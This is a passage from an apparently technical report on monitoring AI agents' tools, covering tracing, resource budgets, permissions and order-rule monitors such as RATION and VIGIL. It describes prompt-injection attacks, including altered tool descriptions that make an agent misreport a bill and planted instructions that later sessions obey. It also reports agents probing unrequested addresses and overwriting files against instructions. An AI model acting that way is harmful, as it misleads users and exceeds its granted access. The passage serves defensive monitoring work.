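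The task identifier shows which calls belong to the same series. Red Hat, which sells software for running agents, describes an agent that created 43 duplicate support tickets by retrying requests that had succeeded but whose replies had timed out. The company doesn't name the deployment, so the example may be hypothetical. A single retry looks like ordinary error handling, and the problem becomes obvious only when the 43 calls appear together.

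### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting records from software. Its basic unit is the span, one timed step such as a tool call, and the spans from one piece of work form a trace. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the steps and their fields common names, so one monitor can read records from different agents. The conventions define separate operation names for invoking an agent and executing a tool.

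OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require an agent's span to record the operation and the model provider. The span must also record the error type if the operation fails, and the agent's name, version and conversation identifier when available. The conventions recommend token counts but don't require them. A team can add its own fields for memory, schema hashes or permission decisions.

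A trace can follow a request across several agents only if each agent passes the trace's identifier to the next. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that doesn't yet do this. Each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs afterwards. Practitioners described similarly scattered logs to NIST, on a larger scale.

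The conventions are not yet stable. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five releases up to version 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model provider, and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol. In May 2026 the official status was still "Development". OpenTelemetry's old page now only directs readers to a separate repository (*Moved*). TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the conventions in that repository are also still in development.

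A renamed field can make a tool's behaviour appear to change. If the invoice tool's records switch to a new name for the token count and the monitor still reads the old one, token use appears to fall to zero. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing software should keep its old version of the conventions unless the user opts in to the new one, so two tools in the same company can use different names for the same field. Each record should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

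### How much recording slows an agent

Developers of several monitors have measured how much longer a task takes with recording switched on.

| Monitor | Test | Added time |
|---|---|---:|
| AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | Three coding tasks, three runs each | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | Three coding tasks, five runs each | 1.7–4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | The same tasks as in Bao and colleagues' AgentSight test | 4.5–8.0% |
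| Agent-Warden | Bursts of process and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2–3.5% |
| XPerf | OpenTelemetry traces of requests to agents | 0.1% |

The last figure comes from *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026). XPerf's tracer records steps in the agents' software, while the other monitors follow events in the operating system, so the figures can't be used to rank the monitors. The smallest figures are also within measurement noise. One task appeared to run 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe, its labelling switched off, than with no monitoring, and Agent-Warden's 0.2% has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points.

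Coding agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so a fixed delay adds only a small percentage to their running time. The same delay would matter more for a currency converter that answers in a few milliseconds.

There is much less evidence about the overhead of monitors that hold a call until they have checked it. The survey of enforcement systems by Dantas and colleagues gives the size of the overhead for only one of six systems, AgentSpec, and only as "milliseconds" per rule. None of the studies in the review measured the effect on the time to finish a whole task. Small delays can add up. If the invoice agent makes 30 calls in a task, and the monitor checks 20 rules before each call at 2 milliseconds per rule (an invented figure), the checks add 1.2 seconds.

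### Storage and private data

XPerf's traces averaged 4.6 MB per request and reached 27.46 MB for one research application. At the average size, a company handling 1,000 tasks a day would collect 4.6 GB a day, or about 1.7 TB a year. A short task like reading an invoice should need less.

The records also contain any sensitive data that people and tools put into them. Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal data in both the prompts and the answers in Datadog's traces. The invoice tool's arguments and results could include suppliers' bank details, so a complete log would duplicate the data the monitor is supposed to protect. OpenTelemetry omits message content unless a team opts in. Monitors such as AgentSight need particular care because they read normally encrypted messages in unencrypted form.

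Hashing hides a value poorly when few values are possible. Anyone with the log can hash every plausible invoice amount and look for a match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key, prevents this as long as the key isn't stored with the log.

### Sampling whole tasks

A company can save storage by sampling, which means keeping only some of the records. The obvious method is to keep each call with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. This works for estimating the average number of tokens per call, but it destroys evidence about combinations. Suppose bank details leave the company through two calls, one that reads an invoice and one that sends an exchange-rate request. The chance of keeping both is

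0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If this happened in 1,000 tasks, the log would contain both calls for an average of only 0.1 of them. Longer patterns are also likely to be lost. For a run of 43 retries like Red Hat's, the log has only about a 7% chance of keeping two or more.

The solution is to sample whole tasks. The software hashes the task identifier and keeps every call in the task if the hash falls in the lowest 1% of possible values. Every component that has the identifier gets the same result, so the components don't need to coordinate. The log takes up about the same space on average, but it now contains both calls from about 10 of the 1,000 tasks.

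The decision to keep a record can use only the information available when it is made. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a span starts, because software may use them to decide whether to keep the span. They include the operation and the requested model, but token counts and errors aren't known yet. Waiting until the task ends makes it possible to keep the records of every task that failed or used too many tokens, but requires holding all records until then.

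Whole-task sampling still misses patterns that span two tasks. In Bao and colleagues' second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file and a later session obeyed it. If each session has a 1% chance of being in the log, the chance of keeping both is again 0.01%. A monitor that enforces permissions also has to check every call before sampling, because sampling drops 99% of tasks. For the invoice tool, a sensible compromise would be to keep short fields such as names, hashes, identifiers and status for every call, and to sample only the full arguments and results. At an illustrative 1 KB per call and 10 calls per task, the short fields for 1,000 tasks a day would take up 10 MB a day.

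## Resource budgets and slow growth in use

A tool can do its job correctly and still use far too many resources. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks raised the cost of a single query by up to 658 times, and notes that an agent may still complete the user's task during such an attack. A check on the result would miss the problem, but the token and time fields in the run's record would reveal it if someone had set limits for them.

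### What to count, and over what period

Seven quantities cover most of what a tool consumes or does in bulk.

| Quantity | What a high value can point to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Long inputs, or a model repeating itself | Work done without a model |
| Calls | Retries and loops | One very large call |
| Write calls | Duplicate or unwanted changes | Excessive reading |
| Processor time | Heavy computation | Time spent waiting for a network |
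| Peak memory | Large files and leaks | Many small runs |
| Money | Expensive models and paid services | Cheap but harmful actions |
| Elapsed time | Stalled services | Fast loops |

An agent's token use grows faster than its number of calls, because the agent normally resends the whole conversation to its model with each call. If every call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, ten calls send 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 input tokens. One oversized tool result therefore adds to the cost of every later call in the task.

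Each quantity can have a limit per call, per task or per unit of time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a test of agents on engineering simulations, combines the first two. In two of its set-ups, the model can produce at most 30,000 tokens per call, and each trial can take at most 200 steps and 2,000,000 tokens of input and output. The total token limit is needed because the call and step limits alone would permit 6,000,000 tokens of output. One set-up also had a cost ceiling of $75, which never ended a run. That record doesn't show whether the ceiling was a sensible last resort or too high to catch anything.

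A rate limit applies to the combined usage of many small tasks. Suppose a faulty schedule starts the invoice tool 500 times an hour, and each run uses 4,000 tokens. Every run stays within its 8,000-token limit, but together they use 2 million tokens an hour, which an hourly limit catches. A burn-rate alert refines this by comparing the rate of token use with a budget for a longer period.

Budgets also have to cover delegated work. If the tool is an agent, it may delegate to other agents, and each of them could start with a fresh allowance. *Concordat* (2026), a system for controlling agents' sessions, deducts a helper's allowance from the budget of the agent that called it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by delegating. The same version didn't enforce the dollar budget once it was exhausted. Concordat has no data on model prices, so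 the application that uses it has to enter the dollar amounts.

A threshold set below the hard limit can also give an agent time to finish properly. In *CEO Arena* (2026), where agents make business decisions in competing markets, the software starts the closing phase once an agent has used 75% of its output or time allowance, so the agent can complete and submit its decision before the hard limit ends the session.

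### Why twice the usual means different things

The simplest budget is a multiple of typical use, such as the invoice tool's 8,000 tokens. How often a normal run exceeds it depends on how much normal runs vary. Resource use often consists of many moderate runs and a few very large ones. A common model for this pattern is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of use follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm, the share of normal runs above *k* times the median is

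1 − Φ(ln *k* / σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With σ = 0.3, about two-thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.35 of the median. With σ = 1.0, the factor is 2.7.

| σ | Normal runs above twice the median | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
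| 1.0 | 24% | 5.2 | 10.2 |

If the invoice tool ran 1,000 times a month, the same rule would produce about 10 false alerts in the first case and 244 in the last. The word "typical" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the median or the mean, and the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher. With σ = 1.0, about 12% of normal runs exceed twice the mean, compared with 24% that exceed twice the median.

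Figures from *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), which tests agents under fixed resource limits, fall between these cases. In its successful runs, the model's responses had a median of 152 tokens and a 99th percentile of 476. If the lengths are lognormal, σ is about 0.49, and about 8% of these responses exceed twice the median. The benchmark caps responses at 1,024 tokens, nearly seven times the median. However, a response that hits the cap ends the run, so the successful runs can't include any response that needed more. A baseline built from successful runs will therefore tend to make the limit that applied to those runs look generous.

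A quantile budget avoids the guess about σ. The team takes records of normal runs and sets the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of them don't exceed. About 5% of later normal runs will then exceed it, as long as the tool's work stays the same. The team can therefore control the false alarm rate directly, but it needs a history of runs, and the threshold doesn't measure harm. For a very regular tool, the 95th percentile may be only a few tokens above the median, a difference too small to need an alert. A budget set as a multiple of the expected amount works from the first day, because the tool's author can declare that amount before anyone has run the tool.

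Both kinds of budget improve if they allow for the size of the task. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a system for checking agents' work against a list of criteria, gives a session with *n* criteria a budget of

*s* × (250,000 + 150,000*n*) tokens,

where *s* is a multiplier that is normally 1. One criterion gets 400,000 tokens and ten get 1,750,000. For the invoice tool, the natural measure of size is the number of pages. If page count explained three-quarters of the variance in the logarithm of token use, comparing only invoices of equal length would reduce σ from 1.0 to 0.5. The share of normal runs above twice the median would fall from 24% to 8%.

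### Budgets from past runs in RATION

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses quantile budgets against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads. In one example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, so only the number of restarts shows that something is wrong.

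The method works as follows:

1. A language model sorts past requests into categories such as payments or scheduling.
2. For each category, the software takes runs without attacks and records three quantities: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens. It sets a threshold for each quantity at the 95th percentile. It also lists the tools those runs used.
3. When a new request arrives, a model chooses the category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a maximum of three emails.
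4. Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the call and the running totals with these limits. It blocks a call that breaks a stated limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would cross one of the three thresholds, the program holds it and instructs the agent to reread the request and reconsider.
5. After each hold, the program raises that threshold by half. The agent may then drop the action or propose it again.

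A threshold of 17,000 tokens therefore rises to 25,500 and then 38,250. An agent that used ten times the original threshold would face only six holds, so the thresholds slow an agent down but don't cap its total use. Requests that fit no category get the highest thresholds and access to every tool, so the least familiar work has the loosest limits.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks of simulated tasks. In each pair of figures, the first is without any defence and the second is with RATION.

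| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The DTap tests used GPT-5.4 and the others used GPT-4.1, an older model. When Du and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on AgentDyn and AgentDojo without a defence, attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The large gains on those two benchmarks were therefore measured on a model that is easy to mislead. DTap is the better guide to newer models, and RATION stopped somewhat more than half of the attacks that succeeded there without it.

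Most of the improvement came from controls other than the resource thresholds. When Du and colleagues switched on the controls one group at a time, the limits stated by users cut successful attacks on AgentDyn from 53.7% to 9.1%, the list of allowed tools cut them to 5.9%, and the three thresholds cut them to 1.4%. The thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70.0% to 63.3%, which is about four tasks if the benchmark has 60, as the percentages suggest. On the telecom part of DTap, the thresholds left successful attacks unchanged at 6.4% and slightly increased completed tasks. Because the thresholds were added last, their measured effect on attacks includes only those that the other controls had missed.

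### Does the choice of percentile matter?

Du and colleagues also compared thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the maximum of past runs.

| Threshold | Telecom: successful attacks | Telecom: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80th percentile | 6.8% | 73.6% | 1.1% | 66.7% |
| 95th percentile | 6.4% | 72.7% | 1.4% | 63.3% |
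| Maximum | 6.4% | 70.9% | 1.0% | 61.7% |

In the table, stricter thresholds did not stop more attacks or interrupt more legitimate work, though both effects would be expected. Agents completed the most tasks under the strictest setting. Chance can explain much of this. When Du and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation five times at the standard setting, the share of tasks completed in the absence of attacks had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points on both benchmarks.

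For AgentDyn, two of the three settings were probably identical. RATION uses an observed value as the threshold, so with fewer than 20 past runs the 95th percentile is the largest value. AgentDyn appears to have about 20 tasks in each of its three domains. Each test held back a fifth, leaving about 16 per domain to divide among several categories. With one run per task, no category could have 20 past runs, and in a category with fewer than five, even the 80th percentile is the maximum. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the percentile is unimportant in a company with thousands of past runs.

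The differences are also small because the response is mild. After a false alarm, the agent loses a turn and can propose the call again. If the program ended the task instead, the user would lose the result, and the choice of percentile would matter much more. With three thresholds at the 95th percentile, about 14% of normal runs would cross at least one if the quantities varied independently. The true share is likely to be lower, because runs with many calls also tend to use many tokens.

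RATION also helped where no attacker was involved. In 12 web tasks where the page the user had named was missing, GPT-5.4 without a defence did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, mostly by probing addresses the user hadn't mentioned. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in any run. Du and colleagues attribute this to the cumulative thresholds, but the test didn't separate their effect from that of the other controls.

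A resource budget can't detect a wrong answer that uses the usual amount of resources. Attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate on telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7% by changing tool descriptions. In one case, the altered description contained an invented rule for rounding bills up. The agent made the correct tool call and received a balance of $75.89, but reported $80.00. The monitor also increased total token use on the telecom tasks by a third.

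New tools have no past runs, so Du and colleagues tried setting limits from requests invented by a model. Attack success changed by less than one percentage point on every benchmark, but on ASB the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. Part of the loss may come from the list of allowed tools, which also depended on the invented requests. For a tool that an agent has just written, a generous declared budget is probably a safer start than a quantile of use on invented requests.

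### Fixed counts

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) relies on fixed limits. In its design, agents with different owners work together under contracts on a blockchain, a shared public record. It has adjustable limits of 40 tool calls and 120 messages. Each step of a task also has its own token budget and time limit, and each service declares the most memory and time it may use. When the monitor freezes a step, a person has to decide whether the alarm was false before work on that step can continue.

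A fixed count is easy to explain and needs no historical data, but 40 calls may be many or few depending on the task. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sets limits by task type. Agents get 20 calls for financial questions, 75 for simulated household tasks, and 30, 50 or 100 for a crafting game, depending on its difficulty. A single limit of 40 would be twice the allowance for the financial questions and less than half the allowance for the hardest crafting tasks.

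A low limit can also stop legitimate work. *WebFovea* (2026), which studies agents that operate live websites, began with a rule that ended a task after ten scrolls in a row, but this stopped an agent that was properly reading a long table. The developers changed the rule so that the task ends only if the page has also stopped changing, which is better evidence that the agent is making no progress. A similar rule for the invoice tool would allow forty calls to the currency converter for forty invoices but stop forty calls for a single invoice.

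### Reserving tokens before spending them

A monitor that adds up tokens after each call detects an overrun only after the money is spent. Suppose the invoice tool has used 6,500 of its 8,000 tokens, and its next request has 1,000 tokens of input and may produce up to 2,000 of output. If the monitor waits for the result, the total may reach 9,500. If two copies of the tool share the budget and send such requests at the same moment, both requests go through because 1,500 tokens remain, and the total may reach 12,500.

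Chen and colleagues prevent this by reserving tokens first. A gateway calculates the most a call could use, here 3,000 tokens, and sets that amount aside before it sends the request. When the reply arrives, the gateway records the actual use and returns the rest to the budget, then checks the result before passing it on. In the example, only 1,500 tokens remain, so the gateway refuses the call before it costs anything. At every moment the accounts satisfy

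*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*,

where *H* is the total budget, *S* is what the task has spent, *P* is what the gateway has reserved for unfinished calls, and *A* is what remains available. Tokens move from *A* to *P* in a single indivisible step, so two copies can't reserve the same ones. If a request times out, its tokens stay in *P* until the gateway establishes what happened. The guarantee depends on the model's provider enforcing the output limit, because otherwise a call could use more than its reservation.

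Reservation requires a larger budget than the tool will spend. Suppose each of three calls uses 1,500 tokens but requires a reservation of 3,000. The run uses 4,500 tokens but needs a budget of 6,000, because the third call needs 3,000 free after the first two have used 3,000. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model could produce 16,000 or 32,000 tokens per call, so a budget of 8,000 wouldn't have allowed a single call. *Concordat* instead limits the next response to the tokens that remain. This makes the whole budget usable, but the response may be cut off partway through.

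To set the budgets, Chen and colleagues divide each past task into subtasks and record the largest budget that any of its subtasks needed. They take the 95th percentile of these values, adjust it for its errors on tasks left out of the calculation, and add 2%. The result applies to every subtask in the same field of work, except that a subtask with an unusually large first request gets more. A small subtask can therefore use many times its normal amount without reaching the limit, so the budget detects faults poorly, although it does limit the damage they cause.

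The tests ran two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 127 customer-service and similar tasks. Without attacks, the budgets barely changed token use or the share of completed tasks. The table shows the Qwen results at the highest intensity of each attack, first without the system and then with it.

| Attack | Tokens per task | Change in tokens | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
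| One tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 → about 211,000 | −76.9% | −3 points |
| Up to four 128 KiB messages that stay in the conversation | 274,700 → 212,800 | −22.5% | −14 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 → 207,200 | −5.1% | +5 points |

These savings come from the whole system, which also limits the size of tool results and drops old conversation between subtasks. The agents in the comparison had none of these controls. A size limit alone might have stopped much of the first attack, so the results can't show how much the reservation step contributes.

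A hard stop can leave many tasks unfinished. Chen and colleagues set aside 10% of the total budget for at most three attempts to resume interrupted work, and retries can't refill this reserve. Under the first attack, agents completed 64% of tasks with the reserve and 23% without it, averaged over all intensities. A team that enforces a strict budget should therefore plan how a stopped task can continue, and reserve a separate, limited amount for that.

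### Growth that a rolling baseline hides

Growth over several weeks can go unnoticed if the only budget is for a single run. Suppose the invoice tool saves notes about suppliers, never deletes them and loads them all at the start of each run, so that its memory use rises by 1% a day. Restarting the tool doesn't fix this form of software aging. Memory use doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.01, or about 70 days, and grows from 200 MB to about 7.6 GB in a year.

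Many monitors compare today's value with a rolling average of recent days. If use grows by a fraction *g* a day, the ratio of today's value to the average of the previous *w* days is

*wg* / (1 − (1 + *g*)^−*w*).

With *g* = 0.01 and *w* = 14, the ratio is 1.08, so the tool's memory use is about 8% above its rolling average on day 20, on day 70 and at the end of the year. A monitor that alerts at twice the 14-day average would detect only growth of about 11% a day or more, which doubles memory use in less than a week. A longer window helps only a little, since even with 60 days the ratio is 1.33. Quantile budgets have the same weakness if the team keeps recalculating them from recent runs, because those runs already include the growth.

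One remedy is to compare each day's memory use with a fixed reference, which the team records during the first two weeks after it accepts a version of the tool. If the reference is 200 MB, a threshold of 1.5 times the reference raises an alert on day 41, and a threshold of twice the reference raises one on day 70. The reference has to change when a new version legitimately needs more memory, but a person should approve the change and record the reason. If the monitor resets the reference automatically with every release, a tool with weekly releases effectively has a rolling baseline again. The rolling average is still useful for detecting sudden jumps, so a monitor can run both comparisons.

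A slope test can detect the growth earlier. The monitor takes the logarithm of each day's median memory use and fits a straight line to it. The slope *b* is the daily growth rate, about 0.01 here. If the days vary around the line with a standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the slope over *n* days is

*s* / √(*n*(*n*² − 1) / 12).

Suppose *s* is 0.1, which means that memory use typically varies by about 10% from day to day. After 14 days, the standard error is 0.0066. The slope is only 1.5 times as large, so the apparent growth could easily be chance. After 28 days, the standard error is 0.0023 and the slope is more than four times as large. Memory use has risen by about 32% by then, and the 400 MB threshold is still six weeks away.

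With enough data, even harmless growth, such as growth that would take ten years to reach the limit, will pass this test. The monitor should therefore also estimate the time left before the tool reaches its limit, which is ln(limit / current use) / *b*. On day 28 that is ln(400/264) / 0.00995, or about 42 days.

The formula for the standard error assumes that each day's deviation is independent of the others. Invoices often arrive in bunches at the end of the month, so several high days may come together and make a chance rise look like a real trend. Windows that cover whole months reduce this problem. A single jump can also look like gradual growth. If a new version needs 20% more memory from its first day, a line fitted across the change will rise even though use was flat before and after it. Fitting each version separately prevents this error.

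### When the work grows instead

Token use may rise only because the tool has more work to do. Suppose the company takes on suppliers who send longer invoices, and the average length goes from two pages to four. If the tool uses 1,000 tokens for its instructions and 1,500 per page, average use rises from 4,000 to 7,000 tokens without any fault. A slope test on tokens per run would still raise an alert.

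Dividing by the number of pages seems an obvious correction, but it creates an error of its own. In this example, use per page falls from 2,000 to 1,750 tokens because the fixed part is spread over more pages. A real increase of 10% in the tool's token use would disappear behind that fall. It is better to estimate both effects at once, for example by fitting

tokens = *a* + *b* × day + *c* × pages.

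Here *c* captures the longer invoices, and *b* shows whether use is still rising among invoices of the same length.

The measure of workload must be something the tool can't influence. If the invoice tool starts sending each request five times, tokens per call stay normal while tokens per invoice rise fivefold. The number of invoices suppliers send is therefore a safer measure of workload than the number of calls the tool makes.

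Statistics can't separate the two causes if workload and time rise together at a steady rate, because many combinations of *b* and *c* then fit equally well. The company can separate them by holding the work constant. Once a week, it can run the 50 test invoices that the accountants keep out of the agent's reach, with the ledger tool switched off, and compare memory and token use with the first week's. Each trial has to start with a copy of the tool's current notes, because a clean installation would have none to load and its memory use would stay at 200 MB however much memory the live tool was using.

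## Permissions a tool holds, uses and tries to exceed

A tool can stay within every resource budget and still read a file it doesn't need. To detect this, a monitor must track which permissions the tool holds, which ones it has used, and which attempts to exceed them the software blocked. The table gives invented figures for 300 runs of the invoice tool.

| Action | Permission | Runs that used it | Refused attempts |
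|---|---|---:|---:|
| Read the invoice folder | Granted | 300 | 0 |
| Read the contracts folder | Granted | 0 | 0 |
| Enter a credit note through the ledger tool | Granted | 1 | 0 |
| Read the payroll folder | Not granted | 0 | 7 |
| Write to the invoice folder | Forbidden | 0 | 1 |

### Unused grants

Access to the contracts folder is an unused grant. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the permissions its work requires, because anyone who takes control of the program also gets any extra permissions it holds. Agents often have far more tools than a task needs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) had a language model list the tools needed for simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The lists averaged 4.1 tools, while the agents had 11 to 28 available.

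The invoice tool may still need the folder even if it hasn't used it in 300 runs. If each run needs the folder with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no use is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 1%. A tool that runs 1,000 times a month could therefore need the folder ten times a month. The 300 runs are even weaker evidence about work that comes only at the end of the year.

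A cautious way to withdraw the permission is to make the tool ask for it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for agents that write their own tools, in which each permission is set to allow, ask or deny. A permission can expire or cover a fixed number of uses, and an explicit denial overrides any grant. Writing a new tool lets an agent request more actions but gives it no new authority over existing files or services. Checking permissions one at a time can miss pairs that are harmful only together.

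### One event or a count

The alert for attempted writes to the invoice folder needs no statistical threshold, because a single write breaks the company's rule, even if the cause is harmless, such as the text recogniser's temporary file.

The payroll refusals are harder to interpret. They could come from an attack, a wrong file path or a grant that is too narrow, so the monitor needs a baseline for the normal number of refusals. Suppose refusals occur independently and average two on a normal day. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, six or more occur on 1.7% of normal days. An alert threshold of six refusals a day would cause a false alarm about once every two months, and a threshold of seven about once every seven months.

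Refusals are seldom independent because agents retry, and one expired password can produce a dozen refusals in a minute. It is better to count the different targets refused during a task than to count every refusal. Seven attempts to open one payroll file probably have one cause, while attempts to open seven different payroll files look more like a search.

First-time uses also need a threshold, because new work is normal. The credit note may simply be the first one a supplier has sent. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for predicting unseen categories, puts the chance that the next access is of a new kind at roughly

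*n*₁ / *N*,

where *N* is the number of recorded accesses and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. If 4,000 accesses include 8 such kinds, the chance is 0.2%. At 5,000 accesses a month, the monitor would initially raise about ten alerts a month for first uses.

The number of alerts depends on the definition of a "kind". Every invoice is a new file, so a monitor that compares file names would raise an alert in every run, while one that compares folders would rarely raise one. The company could limit alerts to first-time writes and first contacts with outside services, where a mistake is likely to do more harm.

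There is little evidence on how well a history of refusals reveals an attack. While testing a behavioural fingerprint for stolen accounts, Shavit tried a signal that stayed high for ten calls after a suspicious one. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 12% of the calls attackers had induced, while checking each call by itself detected 76%. False flags probably explain much of the difference. If 17% of normal calls are flagged, as in Shavit's main test of a similar check, about 85% of windows of ten independent calls contain at least one flag. A history of refusals is therefore useful only if normal work causes few refusals.

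### Rules about order

Some actions are acceptable only after another action, so the monitor has to check the order of actions. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares an agent's calls with the written instructions of the skills it uses. The monitor's policy language has six basic forms of rule, shown here with examples for the invoice tool.

| Form | Example | Earliest point at which a violation is certain |
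|---|---|---|
| Absence | Never write to the invoice folder | At the write |
| Precedence | Check the ledger for an invoice before entering it | At the entry |
| Response | Delete each temporary file after creating it | At the end of the run |
| Bounded response | Delete it within five calls | After five calls, or at the end of the run |
| Resolution | Check the final total; a new draft replaces the old one | At the end of the run |
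| Until | After closing a month, enter nothing in it until an accountant reopens it | At the entry |

If nothing can reopen the month, the last rule means that no entry may follow the closing. A monitor can enforce this rule and the absence and precedence rules by holding each call until it has checked the calls so far. It cannot tell during a run whether a response rule has been broken, because the tool may still delete the file. Every run ends, so the monitor can check the rule then.

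Suppose the invoice tool makes three calls:

1. It reads invoice 17.
2. It checks the ledger for invoice 16.
3. It tries to enter invoice 17.

The precedence rule requires that, if call *e* enters an invoice, some earlier call *e′* checked the ledger for it:

enters(*e*) ⇒ there is an *e′* before *e* with checks(*e′*) and invoice(*e′*) = invoice(*e*).

The monitor blocks the entry at call 3 because the only earlier check concerns invoice 16. If the rule did not require the two invoice numbers to match, that check would satisfy it.

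The monitor blocks an entry if it has no record of the tool checking the ledger, so the record has to be complete. If the tool checked the ledger by a route the monitor doesn't record, the monitor will block a correct entry.

### How VIGIL reaches a decision

VIGIL first converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and part of the output. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then translates the skill's instructions into rules that use only the actions and values found in the run. Ordinary software rejects any rule that uses other actions or values.

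Each remaining rule becomes one query to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. The query combines the recorded facts with the rule's requirement. If they can't both be true, the run has broken the rule. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts, which identifies the call to block.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs, 72 with violations and 80 without. They compared it with a language model that judged the whole run and with two systems, Progent and AgentSpec, that decide on one pending call at a time.

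| Monitor | Violations detected, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---:|---:|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL had a detection rate of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6% on a test set in which almost half the runs contained violations. If only 2% of runs did, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 16%. VIGIL's advantage nearly disappeared on two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation.

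VIGIL's errors had two main sources. It missed some violations that happened inside a script, where it recorded no separate events. In one case, a script created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rule required a check between the two steps. False alarms came from poor translation of instructions. One instruction restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alert when the agent moved a single appointment.

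In a second study, Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills from companies and public catalogues. It raised 44 alerts, of which they confirmed 34 as violations, a precision of 77%. They don't report how many violations occurred in the other 172 runs, so the detection rate is unknown. They also replaced external command-line programs with stand-ins that only logged each request, so VIGIL identified calls it would have blocked but didn't prevent any real damage.

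The confirmed cases were often ordinary mistakes. One agent overwrote a file despite an instruction never to do so. Another kept running Databricks commands after a version check failed, although the skill required it to stop. NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

### Consent and purpose

Rules about personal data also depend on earlier events. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor, C-Trace, for four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law:

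- Consent: where a purpose requires consent, the person's consent must be on record before the agent uses the data.
- Purpose limitation: every use must serve a purpose that the company has declared.
- Data minimisation: a tool call may carry only the kinds of data its purpose requires.
- Erasure: after a person's request for erasure, nothing may disclose that person's identity.

In one example, a customer writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday", and the agent tries to send a marketing email. C-Trace blocks the email because only the company's own opt-in system can create a record of consent. The erasure rule restricts what the agent can do after a request, so C-Trace enforces it by checking past events. When a call would disclose somebody's identity, the monitor looks for an earlier erasure request from that person.

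C-Trace checks its rules with ordinary Python code, which took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event. VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, including 4.05 seconds for translation and 0.27 seconds for the solver. A team that writes and checks its rules in advance can avoid most of that delay.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four simulated services using GPT-4o-mini, which they had set up not to refuse requests. Without a monitor, some kinds of attack caused a violation every time. Microsoft's Presidio, which looks for personal data in each message separately, missed nearly all the consent violations. C-Trace stopped every violation when its data-type labels were correct, but this result mainly confirms that the code follows its own rules.

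Faulty labels made the results worse. When the researchers deleted 10% of the labels at random, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the service and the principle. With half the labels missing, up to 60% got through. Adding wrong labels at a rate of 10% caused false alarms in up to 16% of normal conversations. A company would therefore have to test how well it recognises personal data as carefully as it tests the rules.

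### Comparing calls with the task's aim

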